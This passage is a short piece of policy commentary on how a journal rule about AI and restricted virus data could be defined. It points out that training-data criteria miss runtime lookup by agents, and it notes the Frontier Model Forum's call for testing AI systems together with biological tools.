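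Defining the rule by training data avoids some of this trouble. If an academic group took an open language model and trained it further on restricted virus data, the rule would apply whatever the group called the result. But companies train general models on enormous collections of text, and may not know whether those include published papers containing such data. An agent can also look up data while it works that it didn't learn in training. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to test AI systems and biological tools in combination. Editors can't test combinations by checking a list and two dates, so a simple journal rule would have to leave them to governments and the companies that run the agents.
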